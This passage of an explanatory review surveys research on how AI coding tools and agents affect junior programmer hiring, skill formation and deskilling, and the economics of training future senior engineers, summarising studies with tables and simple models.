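The table is weak evidence that Copilot affected junior and experienced engineers differently, because most of the interval for juniors lies within the one for experienced engineers. Better evidence comes from comparing technical jobs that involve different amounts of coding. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read descriptions of jobs that began between 2018 and 2022 and estimate how much of each was work Copilot could help with, such as writing, testing and debugging code. The share was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers and 22% for quality assurance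 engineers. It ranged from 19% down to 5% for infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers.

The amount of coding in a job and its level of seniority together predicted where hiring fell, though neither did alone. After a review, the estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four jobs with the most coding and positive in the other four. Experienced hiring showed no such pattern. Within the same company, the ratio of junior to experienced hires fell 15.5% in the coding-heavy jobs relative to the others, a statistically significant difference. A general hiring freeze would not produce this pattern, even if it affected junior workers more than others.

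Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four coding-heavy jobs. The estimates imply that adoption lowers that share to 52%. A beginner who can start in cybersecurity or infrastructure may therefore be much less affected than one who can only start by writing code. The study's junior group includes more than new graduates. It covers the two lowest of seven seniority levels, from interns to early-career staff. The software engineers in this group whose graduation dates were known had finished their bachelor's degrees an average of 4.8 years earlier.

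Companies also became choosier about experienced software engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, the share of experienced hires with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points, and these hires had finished their bachelor's degrees 1.3 years earlier, on average, than those hired before. The qualifications of junior hires did not detectably change. Companies also hired 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of positions they filled internally did not change significantly. Experienced programmers who wanted to change employers may therefore have had fewer openings too, even though total experienced hiring looked stable.

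Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot moved technical hiring to India, the most common offshore location for these companies. The estimates were slightly more negative for India than for the companies' home countries, but they are too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of about a third. They also can't show whether companies moved jobs abroad for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

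Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at the average company in the sample fell from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter, which also happens to be 29%. Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's share of that decline in three ways:

| Assumption | Hires lost per quarter | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Every company responds as the average company did to a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only companies that adopted because of a review hire less | About 3 | 19% |
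| All adopters respond as strongly as those companies did | 8.1 | 51% |

By these estimates, wider shocks such as higher interest rates, tax changes and the end of the pandemic hiring boom explain at least half of the decline. Hiring started to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot went on sale to these companies. But the "at least half" estimate depends on an assumption about how companies that rushed to buy Copilot responded, which the study can't measure. They may have cut hiring more or less than companies that waited for a review.

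The data end in June 2025, about a month after GitHub introduced its autonomous agent, so the results describe autocomplete and chat. Agents could replace more junior work, or some senior work as well. The study also covers only large, established companies. A startup might respond to lower software development costs by taking on more projects and hiring more people.

The results also don't show how many programming jobs the whole economy gained or lost. Candidates the adopters turned away may have found work at smaller companies or in other technical jobs. But adopters may also have taken customers from competitors, which then hired fewer people.

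Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and Raymond has received a Microsoft research fellowship. It's hard to say which result would suit the company best, because lower hiring costs appeal to managers but lost entry-level jobs are bad publicity. The larger concern is that outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis without GitHub's internal contract records.

### What share prices suggest about agents

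No comparable study exists for agents, partly because few companies disclose how much they use them. Borri and colleagues instead infer a company's exposure from its share price. For each company they estimate

*r* = *α* + *βF* + *γM* + *ε*

where *r* is the weekly return on its shares, *M* is the return on the whole stock market and *F* is the week's growth in the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter. The constant is *α*, *γ* measures how closely the shares follow the market, and *ε* is what the model leaves unexplained. A company with a high *β* is one whose shares tend to do better when agent use grows quickly, after allowing for the market.

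The economists calculated each company's exposure, *β*, from the 26 weeks up to September 26, 2025, three days before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0. They then followed job postings at 1,784 listed companies. A *β* one standard deviation higher predicted 4.73% lower growth in postings over the next six months. Before the release, exposure had no significant relationship with postings. In a simple comparison, postings rose by about 1% at the least exposed quarter of companies and fell by about 6% at the most exposed quarter.

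As in the Copilot study, postings for senior jobs did not detectably decline, and neither did those requiring at least six years of experience. Postings that expected applicants to use AI tools also held up, while other postings grew 5.2% less for each standard deviation of exposure. But only about 2% of postings mentioned such tools, so beginners can infer little from this about whether learning to use agents will get them hired.

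Share prices are a weak substitute for data on agent use. They move for many reasons, which are hard to separate with only 26 weeks of data. Agent use when the economists measured exposure was also only about half a percent of its level a year later. The most exposed broad industry by this measure was consumer durables, such as cars and appliances, which seems an unlikely place for coding agents to matter most.

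Borri and colleagues checked their measure, *β*, against what companies later disclosed. Companies with a *β* one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their filings over the next six months, compared with an average probability of 5.5%. This suggests that share prices contain some information about agents, but a company can mention agents without using them much.

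The results are particularly weak evidence about programmers. The estimated effect was largest in health care, and small and not statistically significant in high technology and telecommunications. Postings also didn't reliably grow more slowly at companies whose jobs overlap more with what AI can do. Agents may have changed hiring in ways that the occupational scores used to measure this overlap don't capture, or *β* may partly measure something else that hurt the same companies.

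### Seniority-biased change

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied more than 280,000 US companies in many industries. They call a technology "seniority-biased" if it reduces demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the company's work. The 10,433 companies that had done so by March 2025 made up 3.7% of the sample but employed about 16% of its workers.

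From early 2023, junior employment at adopters declined relative to junior employment at other companies, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower. Senior employment kept growing along its earlier trend. As in the Copilot study, slower hiring caused the decline. Juniors at adopting companies became less likely to leave than juniors elsewhere.

A 9% fall in junior employment is compatible with a much larger fall in junior hiring. Suppose a company has 100 juniors, loses 6% of them each quarter and normally hires six to replace them. If it starts hiring 40% fewer, it will have about 88 juniors after six quarters, a decline of 12%. The two studies cover different tools and occupations, so this example doesn't confirm either estimate, but it shows that the estimates don't conflict.

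The companies in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study chose whether to adopt, so selection is a more direct concern for their results than for the Copilot study. They offer some good evidence that it doesn't explain the decline in junior employment. Junior employment at adopters and other companies followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. The decline also appears when they compare juniors with seniors at the same company in the same quarter, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. Juniors at adopting companies also did not respond more strongly than others to unexpected changes in interest rates.

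These checks can't rule out every shock that affects juniors more than seniors. For example, a hiring freeze shrinks the junior group as people move up, even without AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the interpretation of such seniority patterns as contested, partly for this reason.

The decline began in early 2023, which raises the same doubt about timing as the early payroll losses. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring people for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. They can't test this with their data, and Raymond and Dillon can't separate managers' expectations from real productivity gains either. If companies expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover.

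### How beginners can gain most and still be hired less

In early experiments with autocomplete, less experienced developers increased their output the most, so it seems odd that companies would respond by hiring fewer of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain this with a model in which a tool does more than speed up people's existing tasks.

Suppose a company has 100 programming tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest, and each takes one day. Juniors do tasks 1 to 60 and seniors do the rest. A new tool then changes the work in three ways:

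- **Displacement:** the tool does tasks 1 to 20 without a programmer.
- **Productivity:** juniors get 25% more done in a day on their remaining tasks, and seniors 10% more.
- **Reallocation:** because juniors gained more, they take over tasks 61 to 64 from the seniors. These take a junior a day and a half each, even with the tool.

| Stage | Days of junior work | Days of senior work |
|---|---|---|
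| Before the tool | 60 | 40 |
| After displacement | 40 | 40 |
| After faster work | 32 | 36 |
| After reallocation | 38 | 33 |
| After the company takes on 22% more work | 46 | 40 |

Juniors gain more than twice as much as seniors on each task, but the company needs 23% less junior work than before and the same amount of senior work. Experiments that give everyone the same tasks can't detect displacement, because they measure only how quickly people work.

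The productivity gain itself reduces junior work in this example because the company needs a fixed mix of tasks. It can't use more tests or bug fixes unless it also has more features to test and fix. If it could profitably shift toward the work juniors do, it might be worth hiring more juniors as they get faster. Juniors would also do better if they could take over many senior tasks, but that is difficult when the next task up in difficulty requires much more experience.

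Hosseini and Lichtinger used an AI model to identify the tasks in a sample of job postings. After 2023, tasks that AI can help with became less common in adopting firms' postings for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. Tasks that had mainly belonged to seniors did not measurably move into junior jobs. This counts against the hope that beginners with AI will quickly move up to harder work, at least with the tools companies had by early 2025.

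Raymond and Dillon offer a similar explanation for why coding tools affect juniors more than seniors. A junior's coding task is often easy to separate from other work because someone else can specify it, hand it over and check the result. Senior engineers write code as part of designing systems and coordinating with other teams, so a tool that writes code replaces less of what the company hired them to do.

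Juniors could lose work even where AI is no better than they are. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) suggests that experienced employees may now supervise AI tools instead of teams of juniors. If a senior engineer has ten hours a week for code review and reviewing agents' code takes all ten, a junior's work has to wait. Hiring data would look the same if AI were replacing juniors directly, because in both cases the company hires fewer juniors and keeps its seniors.

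## Whether relying on agents erodes programmers' skills

Companies that give juniors' work to agents depend on their remaining programmers to catch the agents' mistakes, yet those programmers now write much less code themselves. In short experiments, people who let AI write their code usually understand and remember less of it. The evidence is much less clear on whether experienced programmers lose existing skills, because researchers have mostly asked them about their skills instead of testing them.

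### Three meanings of deskilling

People use "deskilling" for three problems. One is that an expert's skill fades through disuse. A programmer who used to track down timing errors by hand may be slow at it after two years of leaving them to an agent. To show this, researchers would have to test experienced programmers working without AI, retest them a year or more later, and compare them with similar programmers who kept writing code by hand.

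Another possibility is that a beginner who relies on agents never acquires the skill. Randomized experiments can test this, and there are now several, though most last only an hour or two.

"Deskilling" can also mean that a job comes to need less of a skill. The best evidence of this would be that people without the skill do the job as well as people who have it. This can be good for society, because more people can then do the work, but it is bad for someone who spent ten years becoming an expert.

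Losing a skill does little harm if the job no longer requires it, but it is harmful for programmers to lose, or never learn, skills they still need to check agents' work.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin ran the best-known experiment under an Anthropic research program and reported it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. All of them wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. Anthropic described them as "mostly junior" in its summary, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

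The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One was a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other retrieved records and had to handle missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

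The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone with AI finished, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from about one to seven points, based on the reported effect size.

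The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some errors forced people to learn how Trio works, for example when they started an operation but forgot to wait for its result. The explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because it did not vary the number of errors independently of AI use.

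Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
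| Started with questions, then had AI write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. This doesn't establish that AI is harmless to people who ask it to explain things, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who were more curious or more capable may have asked more questions. *Vibe Coding* also points out that the groups are too small to support strong conclusions.

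The participants had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as possible. Deadlines create similar pressure at work, but a programmer who will use a library for years has more reason to understand it.

### Why other experiments disagree

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. 55 computer science students wrote three short C programs using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group's code scored 89%, against 69% for the search group. But when the students answered questions about the tasks afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap arose during the work rather than from one group forgetting faster.

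This is weaker evidence of lost skill than the Trio quiz, because some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, and people remember less about code they didn't write. Bergh and colleagues also cite an early study of beginners learning Python, in which AI made no significant difference to what they retained after a week.

Studies of whole courses give more favorable results for AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students with 1,069 participants. When exams allowed AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who had not (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between students). When exams barred AI, the difference was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24, so learning with AI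 had no clear average effect on what students could do without it.

The gap in the Trio trial was 0.74 standard deviations, far outside that interval. Courses have teachers, exercises and usually weeks of practice, so students can make up for what they skip on one assignment. But six of the ten studies were not true experiments, and all ten appeared between 2023 and 2025, when students mostly used chatbots.

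In a trial outside programming, AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Being allowed to use AI raised their scores on a test taken without AI by 7.2 percentage points, from an average of 56.3%. A week later, the gain was 3.9 points, from an average of 50%.

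This trial and the Trio trial both provided GPT-4o and set the same time limit, so neither the model nor the time explains their opposite results. The instructions may explain more of the difference. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. Among those who used AI, 61% used it mainly to explain things and only 9% mainly to write for them. Programmers at work are usually trying to finish a feature, which is closer to what participants in the Trio trial were doing. The subject could also matter, because writing essays is different from programming.

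Longer-term evidence is limited. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of competitive programmers practise differently from older ones in a way consistent with AI use, but it could not establish that AI caused the change.

### A trial with a coding agent

The participants in these experiments used chat assistants, and an agent leaves people even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 54 computer science students with an average of more than five years of coding experience. The students had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe, in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The trial therefore compares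 using an agent to having limited AI help, rather than to working without AI.

Agent users finished faster and their games met more of the requirements. But they did much worse on twelve questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

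Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully also showed better understanding. Those who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, while those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. These groups had only seven and six people, and the careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand. The careful reviewers still scored below the chatbot group's average, which suggests that people learn less about code by reviewing it than by writing it.

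The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, which asked what their code contained and what its parts were for. They did not clearly do worse on the fourth, which asked how the program would behave if someone changed a particular piece of code. This makes the results less worrying for code review, because predicting the effect of a change is the skill closest to what a reviewer does with a pull request.

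The trial also offers some evidence that agents reduce the skill a job needs. Chatbot users who knew more about web programming built better games, but prior knowledge made no clear difference among agent users, because nearly all their games worked well. An employer who looked only at the finished games could not have told which students understood their code.

This applies to a small, clearly specified program and doesn't mean that programming jobs as a whole need less skill. Employers have been asking for more experience in the same jobs, although that trend began before agents. One student in the trial wrote of the agent, "I didn't have to think at all." That agent used GPT-4.1, an old model by now, and a newer one would probably make prior knowledge matter even less for getting a small program to work and give users even less reason to learn how the program works.

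### What Anthropic's own engineers report

Studies of students can't show whether experts' skills fade. The most detailed study of that question is by Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, and 55% used it every day for debugging, the skill with the largest gap in the Trio trial. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so they still had to supervise most of what Claude did.

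Some worried about losing the learning that happens by accident. One said that tracking down a hard bug by hand means reading documentation and code that don't help with that bug, but that "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude skips this reading by going straight to the problem. *Agents That Teach* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general and argues that their designers should treat learning as a goal alongside productivity.

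Others were less concerned. One engineer said testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Programmers who normally worked on servers and databases had built user interfaces they would not have attempted before, so their skills were broadening even if some got less practice. Another engineer accepted the loss: "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer". This person thought the skills could come back if necessary but no longer needed them.

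Anthropic calls the central problem the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervision, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. One engineer worried more about this than about being unable to write code alone. Some engineers did tasks without Claude to stay in practice. A senior engineer felt fairly safe because they had learned "the hard way" what a correct answer looks like, but thought a junior engineer would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

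These reports come from employees of Anthropic, which sells the tool. Their answers weren't anonymous, people with strong opinions were more likely to take part, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them shared each worry. The company has little commercial reason to publicize that its product may weaken its engineers' skills, which makes the worries somewhat more credible. But an engineer who says they no longer need to code is also praising the product.

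People may also be poor judges of their own decline in skill. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites researchers who, building on studies of automation in aviation, warn that AI assistants may weaken skills without users noticing. The students in Balepur and colleagues' trial could predict fairly well how much they understood, but it is easier to judge your understanding of a program you just built than to notice a slight decline in your debugging over two years.

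Other studies of professionals do not settle the question. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 95 engineers twice, six months apart, but asked about their experiences rather than testing their skills. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers did better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. The same might be true of expert and beginner programmers who work with agents, but drafting a patent is a very different task from programming.

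Even a test without AI could mislead if researchers gave it only once. In a reading experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost access to AI solved fewer of the remaining problems than people who never had it (76% versus 89%), and skipped more. Those who lost access had used AI only briefly, so they had probably lost patience rather than ability. A programmer who struggles on the first day without an agent may be fine a week later.

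### Are agents like compilers?

Programmers have given up important skills before. Early programmers often wrote individual processor instructions in assembly language, and they reserved and released memory by hand. Compilers now generate those instructions from more readable languages, many of which manage memory automatically. Most programmers today can't do the older work well, yet software has become far more capable. Some Anthropic engineers see agents as the next step, with English as the programming language.

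Compilers are a good precedent for deskilling without much harm. Deskilling did little harm there because programmers can nearly always trust a compiler, so few ever need to read its output. Agents differ from compilers in how often they make mistakes, and in other ways too.

A programming language defines what each statement means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning, but a request in English leaves much more open. If the bookkeeping firm asks an agent for a button that exports invoices, the agent has to decide whether to include cancelled ones unless someone has specified it. Farrag notes that the same prompt can also produce programs that behave differently from one another. Making agents more consistent would not remove the ambiguity, because an agent could leave out cancelled invoices every time even if the firm wanted them.

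Programmers also keep the code they give to a compiler. To change a program, they edit that code and compile it again, so nobody has to maintain the compiler's output. When they use agents, they usually keep the generated code and may never look at the prompt again. Someone then has to understand the generated code well enough to change it, or trust another agent to change it.

An agent's errors are also harder to find than a compiler's. Thousands of companies may use the same compiler, so one company's bug report can protect the rest. An agent's mistake in the invoice export exists only at the bookkeeping firm, so the firm can't rely on others to find it.

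The analogy is better where mistakes do little harm or are easy to see. If an agent writes a script that renames 200 files, the user can check the file names without reading the script. Tests extend this approach to larger programs by checking what a program does without anyone reading its code. But someone has to know what to test, since an export may work with ten invoices and freeze with 40,000.

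As agents improve, people will be able to safely use more software without reading its code. Today, though, code written almost entirely by agents has about four times as many security flaws per line as code written by people. An engineer in Anthropic's study also pointed out that most programmers lost a deep understanding of how memory works when they moved to higher-level languages.

### Learning to check code without writing it

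If people still have to check agents' work, it matters whether they can learn to do so without writing much code. Shen and Tamkin consider debugging, reading code and understanding concepts the most important skills for supervising AI, and expect remembering exact syntax to matter less. Checking also takes judgment about the wider system. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. The code could look fine to someone who understood every line but had never seen such a design go wrong.

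People can probably learn to read code while writing less of it than programmers used to. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an earlier introductory course built around AI tools that emphasized understanding and explaining code. Students in that course traced and explained code as well as students in a traditional course. This doesn't show that people will learn to read code just by using agents at work, where perhaps nobody will ask them to explain it.

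Typing code out seems to matter little for learning by itself. In the Trio trial, participants who retyped the AI's code did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. The two people who scored highest had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, but a group of two is very weak evidence.

If Shen and Tamkin are right that people learn debugging by getting stuck, beginners need errors to solve, though not necessarily in their own code. A junior could practise by fixing an agent's program without asking the agent for help. But agents now run tests and correct many of their own mistakes before anyone sees the code, so the errors that reach people are increasingly the ones agents couldn't find or fix. Those are poor exercises for beginners, who would need someone to set easier ones.

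None of these trials measured the share of serious errors a reviewer catches, which is what matters most to a company. Researchers could have one group of beginners learn by writing programs and another spend the same number of hours reviewing agents' programs, then give both groups unfamiliar pull requests with hidden errors. If those who had learned by reviewing caught as many errors as those who had learned by writing, juniors could learn to supervise agents without years of writing code by hand.

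## Who will train the next senior programmers

Most senior programmers learned their trade in junior jobs. Companies could afford to train them because juniors did useful routine work while they learned. Now that agents do much of that work more cheaply, each company may prefer to hire seniors trained elsewhere. If every company does this, there will eventually be too few seniors to hire.

### How routine work paid for training

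The economist Gary Becker argued that companies have little reason to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the worker as soon as the training is over. Most programming skills are general. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains how the professions dealt with this problem. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so the associate covers the cost of training before leaving.

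The bookkeeping firm had a similar arrangement. In the earlier example with invented wages, a junior saved the firm $60 on each small task. A junior who did only such tasks, at six hours each, would complete about 333 a year and save the firm $20,000, so the firm lost nothing if the junior then left. But an agent now does the same task for $327 less than the junior, so training a junior this way for a year costs the firm about $109,000. To recover the cost of two years' training over the next five years, the firm would have to pay the new senior about $44,000 a year less than rivals offer.

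Juniors could in theory pay for their own training by accepting lower wages, but here even an unpaid junior would cost more than the agent, because the senior's hour of help costs $120 and the agent's version costs $93 including review. Starting pay in jobs exposed to AI has held up so far, which suggests that companies are hiring fewer juniors instead of paying them less.

There is some direct evidence that programmers learn valuable skills from colleagues and take those skills elsewhere. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study of engineers at a Fortune 500 company. The study used office closures and return-to-office rules to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Younger engineers who did got more feedback, later wrote better code, and were more likely to leave for better jobs.

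Some executives foresee the problem. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, called the idea of firing juniors because AI can do their jobs "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", since in ten years nobody would have learned anything (quoted in Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*). But foreseeing the problem isn't enough to solve it, because a company that trains more juniors than it needs pays the whole cost, while its competitors can hire the people it trained.

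### When an apprenticeship still pays

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain as an apprenticeship. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that the model assumes apprentices can't afford to pay for training up front and can't simply promise to pay later. They therefore work in exchange for training, and the expert has an incentive to prolong it.

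AI affects the bargain between expert and apprentice in two ways. An apprentice who knows less than the AI no longer produces anything worth paying for, and a fully trained person may produce more with AI. The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who can only just outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, experts have less knowledge to sell and training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end training altogether.

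A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained programmer can earn *K* a year anywhere, and both sides discount the future at a rate *r*. A junior who already knows enough to earn *x* elsewhere will work unpaid for another *T* years only if

*x* ≤ *K*e⁻ʳᵀ

The expert therefore teaches just slowly enough to keep the junior from leaving. The junior's work over the whole training period has a present value to the expert of *KT*e⁻ʳᵀ, which is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. With training of that length, the expert immediately teaches the junior enough to produce *K*/e, or 37% of an expert's output, then passes on the rest of the knowledge gradually in return for work.

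As long as AI alone can do less than this starting amount, it doesn't interfere with the bargain. If it can do more, the junior has to start at a higher level and has less left to learn. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the simplified version gives these results:

| Trained person's output relative to the AI floor | Length of training | Value to the expert, in years of a trained person's output |
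|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5 years | 1.84 |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.35 |
| 1.25 | 1.1 years | 0.89 |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 0.43 |

A ratio slightly below e does little damage, but the value of training drops quickly as the ratio approaches 1. If getting a junior started costs as much as a trained person produces in a year, training stops being worthwhile at a ratio of about 1.3. This fits Garicano's (2025) warning in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk of collapse is greatest where onboarding is expensive.

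AI can also make training more profitable below the threshold. If it doubles what a trained programmer produces, every value in the right-hand column doubles, so the expert gains more from training at a ratio of 1.5 than before AI. Juniors are therefore worst off if agents improve quickly at working alone but add little to what an expert can do.

The model fits law firms better than software companies. Programmers can learn a lot from public code and documentation, so senior colleagues have less control over how fast they learn. Junior programmers also earn good salaries from the start, which leaves less of the value of their work to pay for training.

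### Learning from weaker mentors

In Ide's model, automation can damage training even if every beginner still finds a job. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices are identical and have no money, while experts differ in skill. Each expert needs several novices for routine work, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for. Novices therefore compete to work for the best experts by accepting lower pay, but their pay can't fall below zero.

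Suppose each expert employs 1.7 novices. The best 59% of experts can then employ every novice, so the whole next generation learns from them. If machines take over some of the routine work and each expert needs only 1.2 novices, the top 83% of experts have to take on novices to employ them all. More novices then learn from mediocre experts and later teach others what they learned.

With *n* novices per expert, output in the long run grows each period by a factor of

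*n*ᶿ

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, is higher when exceptional experts are more common. These numbers come from an illustration in the paper, in which *θ* is 0.5 and machines are twice as productive as novices. Automation cuts growth from 30% to 10% a period, and the discount rate suggests that a period lasts about ten years. Output compared with an economy that never automated the extra work then develops as follows:

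| Periods after automation | Difference in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | About 0% |
| 4 | −16% |

Society gains from automation for about thirty years and loses afterwards. Whether the losses exceed the gains depends on how much weight future generations get. At the discount rate in the illustration, automation lowers total welfare by about 17%, even before subtracting the cost of the extra machines.

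Companies don't prevent this loss because they can't charge novices for all the knowledge they pass on. A novice would pay to work with one of the best experts, but has no money and can't borrow against future skill. The expert therefore ignores part of what the job is worth to the novice and gives the work to a machine.

In Ide's model, AI improves training when it gives the best experts a reason to take on more novices. It can do this by creating new work that needs people, if that work is productive enough. It can also save experts so much supervision time that they run more projects and need more novices overall, but the savings don't help if novices' work remains the slowest part to supervise. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing doesn't harm training. Experts may also teach each novice better when they have fewer.

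The conditions for the supervision effect seem hard to meet in programming today, because code review has become the bottleneck. If agents become reliable enough to need little checking, senior programmers would have more time to teach, but companies might need fewer seniors as well.

The thirty-year estimate is not a forecast, because growth in the model depends on a few exceptional experts whose skills spread only through personal contact, whereas good programming methods also spread through books, shared code and perhaps agents themselves. There is also little evidence so far about where displaced juniors end up. Ide cites press reports that more graduates are going to smaller, less prestigious firms, which fits the model but doesn't show that they learn less there. There is better evidence from other settings. Spanish records show that people who happened to start work when large employers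 were hiring earned more for years afterwards, partly because they seem to have learned more.

### What a smaller intake does to the number of seniors

A shortage of senior programmers would take a long time to appear. Suppose a country has one million of them and 4% leave the profession each year. Every year 50,000 juniors start work, and 80% of them become seniors after six years, so 40,000 new seniors replace the 40,000 who leave.

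Now suppose companies cut their intake by 40%, to 30,000. This is about as large as the estimated fall in junior hiring at companies that Copilot affected most, so it is a severe case for a whole country. The number of seniors doesn't change for six years, because the people about to qualify have already started work. After that, only 24,000 new seniors arrive each year. The number of seniors *t* years after the smaller cohorts begin to arrive is

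*S* = 600,000 + 400,000 × 0.96ᵗ

| Years after smaller cohorts begin to arrive | Seniors | Change | Extra output per senior needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 926,000 | −7% | 8% |
| 10 | 866,000 | −13% | 15% |
| 20 | 777,000 | −22% | 29% |
| Long run | 600,000 | −40% | 67% |

An extra 15% over the sixteen years from the initial cut is less than 1% a year, which seems easy to achieve with agents. A single 30% gain, like the rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues estimated, would cover the shortfall for about twenty years if it applied to everything seniors do. But the 15% has to come on top of any growth in output people would have wanted anyway, so if they also want 30% more software, a 30% gain would leave nothing to cover the shortfall.

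Mistakes would also be slow to correct. If companies noticed the shortage after ten years and immediately went back to hiring 50,000 juniors, six more small cohorts would already be on their way to becoming seniors. The number of seniors would fall to about 808,000 before it began to recover, and closing half the remaining gap would take another 17 years.

The example assumes that companies don't react, but shortages make seniors more expensive and give companies a reason to train juniors. Friebel and colleagues include this reaction in a model whose equation for the number of seniors is almost the same as the example's. If AI makes workers more productive, companies at first have more seniors than they need and freeze junior hiring. The freeze later causes a shortage of seniors and then a surge in junior hiring, and the cycle can repeat several times. Juniors who enter the market during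 a freeze become a "lost cohort", while those who come next benefit from the shortage.

In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors in their model depends only on how fast people learn and leave:

juniors per senior = *dₕ* / ((1 − *dₗ*)*q*)

Here *dₕ* and *dₗ* are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each period, and *q* is the chance that a junior qualifies as a senior. Productivity doesn't appear in the formula, so a productivity gain has no lasting effect on the ratio. Faster learning changes the ratio permanently, because if *q* doubles, companies need only half as many juniors for each senior. A permanently smaller intake could therefore be harmless if agents helped juniors learn much faster or helped more of them qualify.

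This is the best argument against expecting a permanent shortage, but it assumes that AI makes people more productive rather than doing juniors' tasks for them. If agents keep doing beginners' work for less money, a shortage of seniors will have to raise their value much more before training juniors is profitable again.

### Are juniors more profitable than ever?

In February 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks published findings from its retreat on the future of software engineering. In a passage that Willison quotes, it says juniors are more profitable than ever because AI gets them through the early phase in which they cost more than they produce. It adds that they pick up AI tools faster than seniors because they have fewer old habits. It calls juniors a "call option on future productivity", meaning that a company pays a small amount now for the chance of a large benefit later.

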